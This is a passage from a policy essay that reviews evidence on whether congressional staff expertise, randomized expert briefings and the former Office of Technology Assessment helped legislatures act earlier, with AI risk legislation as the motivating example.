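The dissertation *Deep Bench*, by the political scientist Casey Burgat, suggests a third possibility, that the useful part of experience is connections with other staff. Burgat found that when members assign their most important issues to aides, they value these connections as much as years on the Hill, and often more. Committee policy staff were key to getting important bills out of committee, but better-connected senior aides mattered for getting them through the House. If so, years of service are only a rough measure of useful experience.

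### High turnover and lost budgets

Burgat also found that alarmingly high staff turnover in the House was less widespread than many observers fear, but offices that lost an unusually large share of their staff were less active and less successful at lawmaking. Turnover might well be the cause, since a new aide has to learn the subject and rebuild the contacts. But a badly run office would also lose staff and pass few bills, and so would the office of a member who is about to retire. In those cases, keeping the staff wouldn't necessarily help the office pass more bills.

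It would be better to study members who lost staff for reasons unrelated to how they ran their offices. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes such a case. From 1979 the House let the leaders of certain official caucuses, called legislative service organizations, use House resources to hire full-time staff, who gave members research and advice. In January 1995, days after Republicans took control, new House rules abolished the arrangement, and the caucuses' leaders lost those staff all at once while other members did not.

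The author matched caucus leaders with similar members of the same party and compared the two groups before and after 1995. The leaders became less effective by several measures. Leaders of the Democratic Study Group, a large liberal caucus, had been much better than other Democrats at getting their bills out of committee, but they lost most of that advantage.

This is probably the most relevant result for people who want more in-house expertise, because these staff supplied information as well as labour. Its weakness is that Democrats lost their majority that same month, for the first time in 40 years, and the leaders of an influential Democratic caucus may have had more to lose than other Democrats. The author adjusted for positions of power, but a change that large is hard to adjust for. LegBranch itself calls the case somewhat dated.

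### Aides who are about to become lobbyists

In *Exit Strategy* (2020), Michael Shepherd and Hye Young You found that members of Congress who employed aides who later became lobbyists got more legislation done, especially in the aide's last term. These members also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, which are among the subjects that lobbying clients most often pay for. Shepherd and You think these aides work hard before they leave to show potential employers what they can do.

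Lobbying firms do drain Congress of talent, as critics of the revolving door say, but the prospect of a lobbying job may also make aides more productive while they work there and encourage them to learn subjects that Congress needs. AI companies now spend so much on lobbying that an ambitious aide already has a good reason to learn about AI. But aides may concentrate on the parts most useful for getting a lobbying job. There is plenty of paid work for someone who understands data-centre permits or chip exports, and probably much less for someone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

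If some of the most productive aides are working partly with their next job in mind, the other studies are also harder to interpret, because a high output of bills isn't necessarily a sign of a well-informed office.

### Why none of this measures technical knowledge or timing

None of these studies measured whether aides understood the technology in a bill. The closest evidence is Kao and Ji's test, which found that offices with a wider mix of degrees produce slightly more. Moving from an office near the bottom of the range to one near the top added less than 1 percent of a standard deviation, or roughly one extra bill every 20 months. Their categories also group a doctorate in machine learning with other advanced degrees, so the test provides little evidence about engineers.

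Longer service might even go with less technical expertise, since every year in Congress is a year away from technical work. The finding about long-serving aides supports keeping experienced staff, but it would be a stretch to use it to justify hiring engineers, except perhaps to work alongside those staff.

The studies also don't measure how soon legislators act on a problem. The Legislative Effectiveness Score treats a law signed at the start of a Congress the same as one signed two years later. Kao and Ji show how quickly a new aide changes an office's output, but not how early the office takes up a particular problem. An office that produces more bills might reach its first AI bill sooner, or it might just produce more bills on other subjects.

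The same records could support a better test, because bills have dates and LegiStorm's profiles list aides' degrees and previous jobs. A researcher could apply Kao and Ji's method only to aides with technical backgrounds, and to the date of an office's first AI bill. Few aides have such backgrounds, so the sample would be small, and the test would probably have to measure bills introduced rather than laws passed. Even with seven years of bills on every subject, Kao and Ji found that too few became law to reliably detect an aide's arrival from an office's laws, and laws on AI risk are much rarer.

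## Do legislators act differently when they are given expert information?

Members choose their own staff, so the payroll studies could not fully separate the effect of a good aide from the effect of the member's own interest. Since 2015, a few researchers have avoided this problem in American legislatures by randomly choosing which members receive information or which bills it covers.

### Briefings on veterans' bills

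In 2015 the political scientist Adam Zelizer was an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a state legislature that he doesn't name. The legislators were part-time and had few staff. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), describes how he offered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house briefings on four bills each, drawn at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. He met members one at a time and gave them a one-page report on each bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He told them the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

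The main outcome was cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to another member's bill. Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). The journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018), reports this as a 60 percent rise, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was. The briefings produced about 16 extra signatures across 304 pairings of a member with a briefed bill.

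The content of the briefings probably mattered, not just the reminder that the bills existed. Zelizer tested this by looking at bills that reached the floor, which every member must have heard of by then. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the others (5.2 points).

The same legislature had lost a source of expertise a few years earlier, when it abolished a joint committee on veterans' affairs as part of a wider reorganization. The median House member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans' bills in the committee's last term and 4.7 percent in the next. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall similarly. Members introduced slightly more veterans' bills than before, 43 compared with 40, but fewer colleagues signed them. This was not an experiment, and a committee does more than supply information, so the loss of expertise may not explain the fall.

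### A critical briefing lowered support

Most of the briefings presented their bills favorably. One bill had a drafting error serious enough to bring out powerful lobbyists against it, and Zelizer's briefing on that bill was critical. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 21 briefed members voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the other 55. The numbers are small, and Zelizer acknowledges that he singled out this bill after the fact. He also tested only whether the briefing lowered support, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance.

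The sponsor had fixed the error by the time the bill reached the floor, but members who had heard about it still held back, so the warning seems to have influenced them even after the fix. Large AI bills go through many drafts, and a member who learns that an early version has an unworkable definition might keep distrusting the bill after someone repairs it. Unlike an expert who visits once, a permanent aide can tell the member about the repair, which is one of the better arguments for in-house expertise.

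The briefings also worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a member had signed the same sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average inclination, those who were briefed cosponsored 10.7 percent of the time and the others 5.1 percent. Among members who rarely signed that sponsor's bills, the briefing made almost no difference. Zelizer concludes that better information can increase polarization, because it helps members act on leanings they already have.

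For AI, this means expert advice doesn't inherently favor passing or blocking laws. After talking to a specialist, a senator who already worries about dangerous models may become more willing to sign a sound bill and less willing to sign a careless one. A senator who thinks the worry is overblown probably won't change their position. So whether more expertise brings an AI risk law sooner depends partly on the quality of the pending bills, which advocates of technical hiring rarely discuss.

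### Information spreads, but mostly before a vote

Zelizer ran the briefings again in 2016, with 81 members and 16 new bills. Most members shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends, so he could also check whether briefing one member changed an officemate's behaviour. Across both years, a briefing raised a member's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9). If only an officemate got the briefing, the member's cosponsorship rose by 3.5 points (1.6). If both did, it rose by 11.8 points (2.9), more than the two effects added together.

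This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only a few experts, since an expert's information might also reach members they didn't brief. But no member in the study shared an office with someone from the other party, so information that spreads this way would stay within one party.

The effect on officemates also depended on how far the bill got, at 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Members seem to ask their colleagues about a bill mainly once they have to vote on it. Direct briefings worked at least as well on bills that died in committee (5.2 points) as on those that reached the floor (3.4 points), though neither estimate is precise. If the same is true of AI, experts who wait for questions will mostly get them late, and the ones who might help a legislature act sooner are those who approach members without being asked. No trial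 has tested this directly, and none recorded whether a briefing made anything happen earlier.

### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

In the 2016 trial, another group received the same kind of briefing from a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who hosted a public access television show and had once interned in the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this comparison and three later trials in a northeastern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In the later trials, lobbyists for colleges and universities sent research on higher education funding to a random selection of members, and the researchers counted how many tweeted their support.

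| Trial | Source of the research | Measure of support | Without the research | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, southeastern state | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2016, southeastern state | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, northeastern state | College lobbyist, by email | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, northeastern state | Same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% |
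| 2018, northeastern state | Head of a trade association, by email | Tweets | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues plausibly infer that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. This is consistent with the interviews about health policy in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, where one legislator said it would be great if "our bill ideas were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

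But the trials are weak evidence for comparing staffers with advocates. Only the 2016 trial in the southeastern state included a staffer, and the other three relied on emails that some members may never have opened. In the 2016 trial, two popular bills landed disproportionately in the staffer's group by chance. Adjusting for that reduces the staffer's effect from about 10 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could well be zero. The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The staffer was apparently Zelizer, since Camp and colleagues say it was the same person as in 2015. If so, the trial compared one volunteer with one of the researchers, who may simply have been better at briefings.

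Camp and colleagues also mention an experiment by other researchers in which lobbyists did change legislators' positions when they took the legislator's aide to dinner, but not when they made the same pitch in the capitol building. Lobbyists' influence may not come from their expertise, in which case hiring rival experts wouldn't reduce it much.

### More supporters, but no more laws

Zelizer's trials of caucus discussion come closest to testing whether information changes what happens to a bill, because he randomized bills instead of members. In the first trial, 16 members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators put forward 45 bills they were willing to present, and caucus staff drew one of each member's bills at random for discussion. Only nine members turned up to present, which left 25 bills in the study, including the nine chosen for discussion.

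Members of the other party cosponsored 3.9 percent of the bills that staff had not chosen, and discussion raised that rate by 4.4 percentage points (standard error 2.5). Support from the sponsor's own party didn't change. Zelizer thinks members learn more from hearing about the other party's bills because they know least about them.

He repeated the trial the next year and published both as *Talking Shops*. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) reanalysed the data in *Talking* and found that the main results held up under different statistical choices. But the effects were small. Across all legislators, discussion raised cosponsorship by 2.0 points (standard error 1.6), which is compatible with no effect. The effect was clearer among members of the other party who had been in the room, at 5.9 points (standard error 2.9).

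The trials found no evidence that discussion made bills more likely to pass or attract amendments. In the first trial, 29 percent of the undiscussed bills became law, and the estimated effect of discussion was a fall of 5 percentage points. But the standard error was 18 points, so the true effect could be anything from a large fall to a rise of 30 points. A trial would need roughly 700 bills to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 29 to 39 percent. These results therefore don't rule out an effect on either passage or amendments.

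There is still good reason to expect little effect. Every bill in the first discussion trial that reached the floor became law, so winning the floor vote was not the hard part. Similarly, only six of the 16 bills in the 2015 briefing trial reached the House floor, and only the one with the drafting error drew any votes against. Zelizer says the other ten usually failed because of their cost. One would have let students training as military officers keep a state scholarship for longer. It probably died because it cost $200,000 a year, which more signatures would not have changed.

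More cosponsors may not do much for the AI bills awaiting a House floor vote. The extra names could help a little, because sponsors collect cosponsors partly to show leaders that a bill is popular.

Zelizer also describes a bill that passed both chambers and was then recalled. A first-term Democrat wanted to require booster seats for children up to age twelve, and a Republican agreed to cosponsor the bill when she or he discussed it at a caucus meeting. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House passed it with two-thirds in favour, including most Republicans. While it awaited the governor's signature, Tea Party activists and conservative radio attacked it as government interference in parenting. Legislators recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the House now against. Republicans then withdrew their names from the sponsor's other bills.

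The caucus had the facts about child safety but failed to predict who would be angry, and a car-safety engineer on the staff probably would not have predicted that either. An AI bill could easily cause similar unexpected anger if, for instance, people who use a popular free model discover after the vote that the bill restricts it.

### A trial in Congress

All of those trials took place in state legislatures. The main randomized trial in Congress tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a Pennsylvania State University programme that matches congressional offices with outside researchers. Its staff interview an office about what information it wants, train researchers with relevant knowledge, and arrange meetings, which can lead to briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Offices seem to want this help. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to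 *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested the programme on child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 offices in the Congress of 2019–20 to the programme or to a control group that got publicly available research material. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to a control group that got ordinary training materials. They followed the offices' bills for six months.

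The offices introduced 405 bills on children and families in that time, and 108 of them contained research language. According to Crowley and colleagues, 23.3 percent more of the treated offices than of the control offices introduced at least one such bill. This figure counts offices, though people sometimes quote it as 23 percent more bills. The paper's main text gives no confidence interval, but if the two groups were equal in size and the figure means percentage points, a rough 95 percent interval is about 4 to 43 points. The programme probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

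Treated offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a child and family bill, but they were about 21 percent less likely to introduce one without research language. The programme therefore changed how offices wrote their bills but not whether they wrote them, as intended. Crowley and colleagues say they weren't trying to increase the number of new laws.

"Research language" also covers calls for new studies, along with references to scientific findings and statistical results. A bill that orders an agency to study a problem for two years would count as a success, the same as a strong bill built on good evidence. If technical advisers make legislators more cautious, that caution might take the form of ordering studies. The measure also doesn't show whether the cited research was accurate, whether it shaped the bill's provisions, or whether the sponsor added citations to a finished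 text.

The survey of congressional staff found a modest change in attitudes. Staff in treated offices placed 7 percent more value on research as a way of understanding issues (p = 0.04). They didn't differ from the control group in how much they valued it for deciding on specific policies or for arguing a case.

In an article for Issues in Science and Technology called *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott later wrote that behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. This suggests one way their programme could lead to more laws, but nobody randomized the citations, which is also a weakness of the similar finding that Kornberg and Kinsella cite. The trial itself did not follow bills past introduction.

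### Training the staff who are already there

Congress could train its existing aides instead of bringing in outside experts. The most detailed study of such training, Fong, Lowande and Rauh's *Expertise acquisition in Congress* (2024), examines which aides choose to become experts. It matches payroll data with ten years of records from three nonprofit groups, including POGO, that teach congressional staff how to investigate the executive branch. The study is not a randomized trial and doesn't measure what the training achieves. The courses are free and voluntary, and range from seminars of about an hour to two-day boot camps. The latest boot camp, in February 2026, had 32 staffers from 27 offices (POGO, *Oversight in Action*, 2026).

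Offices whose member was staying in Congress sent 36 percent more staff to training than offices whose member was in their final term. Fong and colleagues explain this with a distinction from labour economics. Some skills are useful to many employers, so workers will spend their own time learning them. Others are useful mainly in the current job, and workers learn them only if they expect to stay and their employer bears some of the cost. Knowing how to run a congressional investigation seems to be the second kind.

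Trained staff stay in Congress longer, but this probably reflects the kind of aide who signs up. Fong and colleagues found no evidence that attending a course lengthened careers compared with only expressing interest in one. POGO mentions the longer careers in its account of the research, headlined "Study Shows POGO's Oversight Trainings Increase Congressional Capacity". The direct evidence of learning is a survey around one boot camp in 2020, in which attendees' scores on a knowledge test rose by about one more correct answer than those of staff who didn't attend. Nobody followed up to see whether attendees' offices acted differently.

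Fong and colleagues' theory is more useful for AI than their results are. They suggest that many employers may want knowledge of a policy subject, and this is surely true of AI. If so, congressional aides will learn about AI for their own careers without being pushed, but Congress will struggle to keep them afterwards. A training programme could then steadily produce well-informed aides who leave for AI companies and lobbying firms, and in-house expertise might hardly rise.

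### Would this work on a heavily lobbied issue?

Veterans' bills were about as favourable a subject as a researcher could find for showing that a one-page report can influence legislators. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, the veterans' committee no longer existed, and almost nobody opposes helping veterans, so the report had little competition. By contrast, AI companies have hundreds of lobbyists in Washington, and a member of Congress who wants a one-page report on an AI bill can get several the same day. Zelizer doubts that a page from a caucus would change a senator's position on something as prominent as Obamacare.

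Camp and colleagues offer one possible explanation for their results: the more pressures a legislator faces, the less effect each can have. Donors, party leaders, constituents and the press can't all have large, independent effects on the same vote, so most appeals have to fail most of the time. An expert briefing would probably have a smaller effect on an issue with many competing pressures than the 5 points it had on an issue with few.

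Republicans and Democrats may not be using the same evidence, since they share only 5 to 6 percent of their scientific citations, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025). Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarizes a study of congressional staff and fellows working on energy, natural resources and science. In that study, 58 percent of the fellows, who have scientific training, said that other factors outweighed the science. Those subjects are among the most polarized in Congress, so the figure may be lower for other topics.

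Information about voters' opinions seems to influence legislators much more than technical research does. Zelizer cites an experiment in which some legislators became up to 50 percentage points more likely to vote against a tax cut after learning that their constituents opposed it. In another, emails from a grassroots campaign raised votes for a smoke-free workplace bill by 8 to 14 points. A good opinion poll might therefore do more than a machine-learning engineer to make a legislature act on AI risk sooner, although it wouldn't help write the law.

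There are some reasons to be more hopeful. The strongest sign that a briefing can change a vote came from the one bill in Zelizer's trial that lobbyists fought over. If members discount what lobbyists tell them, they may also value a trusted neutral source more on an issue where nearly everyone else has a stake. AI is not yet as divided by party as health care is. Sponsors of AI bills include pairs like Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Many members probably haven't settled on a position, and they are the most likely to respond to information, but there may be fewer of them each year as the parties and donors take sides.

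Researchers could test this by randomizing which AI bills get an expert briefing. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2026, enough to detect a moderate change in how many pass. Researchers could also record the date of each hearing and vote, which none of these trials used as an outcome.

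## Did the Office of Technology Assessment help Congress act earlier?

OTA, which worked for Congress for more than 20 years, was a far larger source of expertise than the briefings in the randomised trials. Nobody chose its subjects at random, so its history can't prove what would have happened without it. But there are good records of when members asked for help, when they got it and when they legislated.

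### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was voting on fast-growing budgets for space and science. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees far too often relied on the testimony of "the very scientists who will spend the money". He proposed a science office for Congress, but the bill never reached the floor.

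Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces a second motive for the office to Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee. Daddario worried about the side effects of new technology, especially on the environment. From 1966 he promoted "technology assessment", hoping it would let Congress see harms coming. Industry critics called it "technology arrestment", and an economist told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight. Daddario denied that he wanted to regulate every gadget. He and his allies began presenting the office mainly as a source of information that didn't depend on the President.

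Members still feared giving power to outsiders. The original bill set up a board of eleven, only four of them members of Congress. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the President would in effect control the other seven votes. He persuaded the House to put members of Congress in charge instead, so they would decide what OTA should warn Congress about. The House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, and President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

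### How the office worked

In its final form, the office's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and a nonvoting director. The chair of any committee could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but other members of Congress had no right to request one.

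For each study, OTA's staff brought in outside advisers and contractors. At first the contractors wrote most of the reports, but congressional staff found them too technical, so OTA's staff took over the writing, as former OTA assistant director Peter Blair described in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. He also said that OTA made a recommendation only in its first assessment. After that it set out the options and their likely consequences and left the choice to members. Some senators read the one-page summaries, which the staff called "Senator-sized", but the most serious readers were the staff of the committees that had asked for the work.

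OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 ($8.6 million to $33.4 million in 2019 dollars). Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors did much of the work. By the time it closed, OTA had produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### From a request to a law

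OTA's study of lie detectors is a good case for tracing the path from a question to a law, because the dates are clear and the law closely matches the evidence.

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Fear or anger can cause the same changes as lying, so the machine doesn't detect lies, and the examiner has to judge what the readings mean. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources wrote in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) that the technology had hardly changed since the mid-1920s.

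In 1983 the Defense Department wanted to use polygraphs to screen people with access to secrets. On 3 February, Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked OTA to review the research on whether polygraphs worked. Five weeks later, President Reagan ordered agencies to change their rules so that they could require employees to take a polygraph test during leak investigations. The committee's *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983) records that Brooks didn't ask OTA about privacy, ethics or the Constitution.

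OTA set up a panel of twelve advisers, including the president of a polygraph firm, a union official, and two psychologists, David Lykken and David Raskin, who favoured different ways of questioning suspects. OTA also surveyed federal agencies about their use of polygraphs, though the CIA declined to answer because the information was classified. OTA presented its findings at a hearing on 19 October, less than nine months after the request, and published them in November as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983).

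OTA concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy, because accuracy depended on how examiners used the test. The best evidence was for investigations of a specific crime, where the police usually had only a few suspects. In ten field studies, examiners correctly identified 86 percent of guilty people on average, but they also judged 19 percent of innocent people to be lying, and 75 percent in the worst study. For screening employees, OTA found only four relevant studies, all with serious flaws.

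Another problem with screening is that even an accurate test mostly catches innocent people if very few of those tested are guilty. *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, illustrated this with a hypothetical example. If 50 of 1,000 employees are guilty and the test is right 95 percent of the time, it catches about 47 of the guilty but also flags about 47 of the 950 innocent employees.

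| Guilty people among 1,000 tested | Accuracy of the test | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | about 47 | about 47 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | about 50 |
| 1 | 99% | 1 | about 10 |

Congress eventually passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, but it took much longer than the study did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The House Committee on Government Operations finds no scientific support for polygraphs |
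| 1976 | The same committee recommends that federal agencies stop using them |
| February 1983 | Brooks and Horton ask OTA for a review |
| November 1983 | OTA publishes its study |
| 1985–86 | The House passes a ban for private employers, but the Senate doesn't vote before the Congress ends |
| November 1987 | The House passes a ban again, by 254 votes to 158 |
| June 1988 | President Reagan signs the law |
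| December 1988 | The law takes effect |

The law came more than four and a half years after OTA's study and 23 years after the committee's first warning. By then employers were giving about two million polygraph tests a year, up from an estimated 300,000 in 1974 (Cullen 1990, *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*).

Brooks had asked about federal employees, but the law protects only people who work for private employers. Congress limited the Defense Department's use of polygraphs for screening but did not stop it.

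Even so, much of the law reflects OTA's evidence. It bars most private employers from testing job applicants or testing employees at random, which together made up about 85 percent of private testing. They may still use a polygraph on an employee they reasonably suspect when investigating a specific loss, but they can't dismiss anyone on the result alone. The Senate committee quoted OTA on the lack of evidence for screening, and its report repeats the figure of 47 innocent people in every 1,000. However, security firms and drug companies won exemptions that let them keep testing applicants, although OTA had found no good evidence that this works.

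### Did the study bring the law forward?

OTA arguably did help Congress act earlier. Members had introduced almost 50 bills to restrict private testing since 1973, and none had become law. The House passed such a bill within three years of OTA's study.

The study may also have helped to produce a bill that Reagan would sign. The House bill made exceptions for particular industries. The Senate bill treated tests differently according to the evidence for them, a distinction OTA had drawn. Bankers, restaurants and retailers opposed the House bill but supported the Senate's. The administration also preferred the Senate's version, Cullen reports, and there didn't seem to be enough votes in the House to override a veto. The November vote of 254 to 158 was short of two-thirds. If the Senate had copied the House bill, a veto might well have delayed the law by years.

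But other pressures were pushing Congress the same way. Private polygraph testing had grown enormously, and so had the number of workers with a grievance. One witness calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year failed a test and suffered for it at work. Unions had lobbied for a ban for years, and the American Medical Association testified that polygraphs were only somewhat better than chance. The main Senate sponsor, Edward Kennedy, had been the first chairman of OTA's board and needed little prompting from the office to take an interest in the subject.

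State laws weaken the argument further. By OTA's count, 19 states and the District of Columbia had made it illegal by 1983 for employers to ask workers to take a polygraph test. Those legislatures acted years before Congress and without OTA's study. Their laws didn't work very well, because an employer in Maryland could send an applicant to be tested under Virginia's rules. The Senate committee gave that loophole, which had nothing to do with the science, as one reason for a national law.

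Brooks also acted before OTA presented its findings. In July 1983, almost three months earlier, he won an amendment that stopped the Defense Department from putting its new rules into effect until April 1984. He argued that the rules ignored what his committee had recommended in earlier reports.

### A warning that Congress already had

Those earlier reports were also early warnings that didn't lead to a law. In 1965, seven years before OTA existed, the committee found no scientific evidence to justify polygraphs. It repeated the finding in 1976 and went further in its recommendations. Congress had still not passed a law on private testing when OTA reached broadly similar conclusions about screening in 1983.

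After the 1965 report, an interagency committee recommended that federal agencies generally stop using polygraphs. Excluding the National Security Agency, federal testing fell from 19,796 examinations in 1963 to 3,865 in 1973, then rose to 12,925 by 1982. OTA's study partly obscures this decline. It reported that federal testing in 1982, at about 23,000 examinations, was higher than at its last known peak in 1963, but only the 1982 figure includes the National Security Agency. The committee's warning probably changed what agencies did, at least for a while, but private employers were free to ignore it.

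So a shortage of knowledge can't explain most of the delay. In 1983, OTA specified more precisely which uses of the polygraph had some evidence behind them. That is very useful for drafting a bill but less useful for persuading a majority to care, and a majority didn't care enough until millions of people were taking the tests.

### Was OTA an early-warning office?

The 1972 law that created OTA listed early warning as one of its purposes, but Kunkle argues that OTA mostly did other work because Congress kept control over which subjects it studied.

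The pattern started with the first study, which Kennedy wanted in order to settle a dispute in his health subcommittee between manufacturers and government experts over generic drugs. The plan had been to consult OTA's outside advisory council before choosing subjects, but the council wasn't due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings asked why they were waiting, and Daddario, by then OTA's director, agreed to go ahead without it. The council's members had expected to help choose subjects, but the board instead asked them to react to ideas that came from committees. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

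The second director, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, tried to restore the early-warning role. He drew up a list of subjects that OTA thought Congress would need to understand. Many of the committee chairs on the board disliked the list because it took limited staff time away from their own requests. Peterson lasted about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, ran OTA for 14 years and surveyed committees annually about what they needed.

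Blair thinks Peterson overreached but doesn't accept that OTA lacked foresight. His best example is electricity. In the 1980s OTA saw that the power industry was in trouble, with nuclear plants running far over budget and too few transmission lines. Partly because committees informally urged it to, OTA studied what would happen if Congress allowed more competition. Most utilities were telling Representative John Dingell, who chaired the committee responsible, that the system would fall apart under competition. OTA found that competition was technically possible if Congress was careful, and Blair says events proved this right.

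This may be the clearest way for an expert office to speed up a law. The utilities had a technical objection that members couldn't judge for themselves, and OTA removed it. An AI company makes the same kind of objection when it tells Congress that nobody could comply with a proposed safety test, and sometimes the company will be right. But OTA was helping members with a dispute they were already in. Blair helped run the office, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and he doesn't say how much sooner Congress acted because of the study.

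He also says that OTA was "pretty early" in the debate over climate change. If so, that early knowledge did not lead Congress to limit the country's carbon dioxide emissions while OTA existed.

Unwelcome findings also brought OTA political attacks. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, arguing that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles wouldn't work. The administration accused OTA of revealing defence secrets, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged political bias. The charge about secrets didn't hold up, and OTA later published two longer critical assessments. But Kunkle thinks it largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. An office that warns Congress early about AI would often have to contradict a President or a powerful industry, and OTA's experience suggests that it would then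 have to be careful for years.

### Were the reports too slow?

The most common complaint about OTA, from both supporters and critics, was that its reports came too late. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that outside review and the wish to be comprehensive could stretch a study to 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived "well after the decisions had been made".

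Blair conceded to Statecraft that timeliness was one of the reasons Congress closed the office, though he thinks every agency that advises Congress has the same problem. It was perhaps worse at the National Academies, which advise the government on science and where he later worked. Other defenders point out that, besides producing long reports, OTA's staff briefed members, testified at hearings and wrote short memoranda while studies were under way. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, instead called the reports so timely that many were still useful in 2006.

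Holt's remark is about how long the reports lasted, which doesn't help a member who needed one sooner. But the complaint that OTA was slow assumes that Congress was moving quickly. Congress often does move quickly on budgets, which have a deadline every year, but it didn't on private polygraph testing. OTA took nine months to report, and Congress then took more than four years to act. A faster report would have made almost no difference, and the report is rarely the slowest part of passing a law that regulates a technology.

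Delay matters more with AI, because a report that takes 18 months could describe models that nobody uses any more. One response is to write shorter reports, and the office proposed in 2026 would have two weeks to answer each question. Kunkle saw the problem with this in 1995, when Walker wanted OTA to do quicker work tied to the budget. An office that only answers urgent questions is hard to tell apart from the Congressional Research Service, and it has even less chance of raising a subject that nobody has asked about. Blair would have the office produce both short and long reports. That seems sensible, but when he was at OTA, urgent requests tended to take priority.

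### Why it stayed neutral, and what that cost

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, is the best-known study of OTA. It compares OTA with the other agencies that work for Congress and attributes its neutrality to its position within Congress. Experts who work for a President have one boss and do well by supporting that President's policies. OTA had to please committees in both chambers and a board split evenly between the parties. Any of them could harm it, so the safe strategy was to take no side.

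OTA's strategy of neutrality worked for a long time. By 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided firm positions, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). Neutrality also helped with lawmaking. During the Clean Air Act debates of the late 1980s, both sides of a committee could ask OTA's staff to model how a proposed provision would affect a particular state. The polygraph bill's sponsors included both Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, a conservative Republican from Utah, and evidence from an office that either party distrusted would have been much less useful to them.

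But a neutral office is poorly suited to raising an alarm. A report that lays out four options and the advantages of each gives members no particular reason to act this year. Bimber also observed that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills, so members have to deal with its findings whether they like them or not, but no step in passing a law required anyone to read an OTA report. This probably made OTA easier to ignore, and it also made the office an easy target when a new majority wanted to cut spending in 1995.

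*The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment's own farewell collection, refers to "the many items of legislation it influenced". The polygraph law and the work on the Clean Air Act support that claim. But there is little evidence that OTA influenced when laws passed, as well as what they contained. The two best candidates are the polygraph law, which OTA may have saved from a veto, and the opening of the electricity industry to competition. In both cases, members had already taken up the subject, and OTA helped by settling a technical dispute that stood in the way.

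OTA closed decades before Congress began to debate AI risk, so nobody can know whether it would have prompted a law. Judging by its record, a similar office would be most likely to save time once a serious bill existed. Someone else would probably still have to get the committee to write that bill.

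## What changed after Congress closed the office?

The Republicans who took over the House in January 1995 had promised in their Contract with America to shrink the federal government, including Congress. Party leaders cut House committee staff by about a third and reduced the budgets of Congress's support agencies, but OTA was the only agency they closed.

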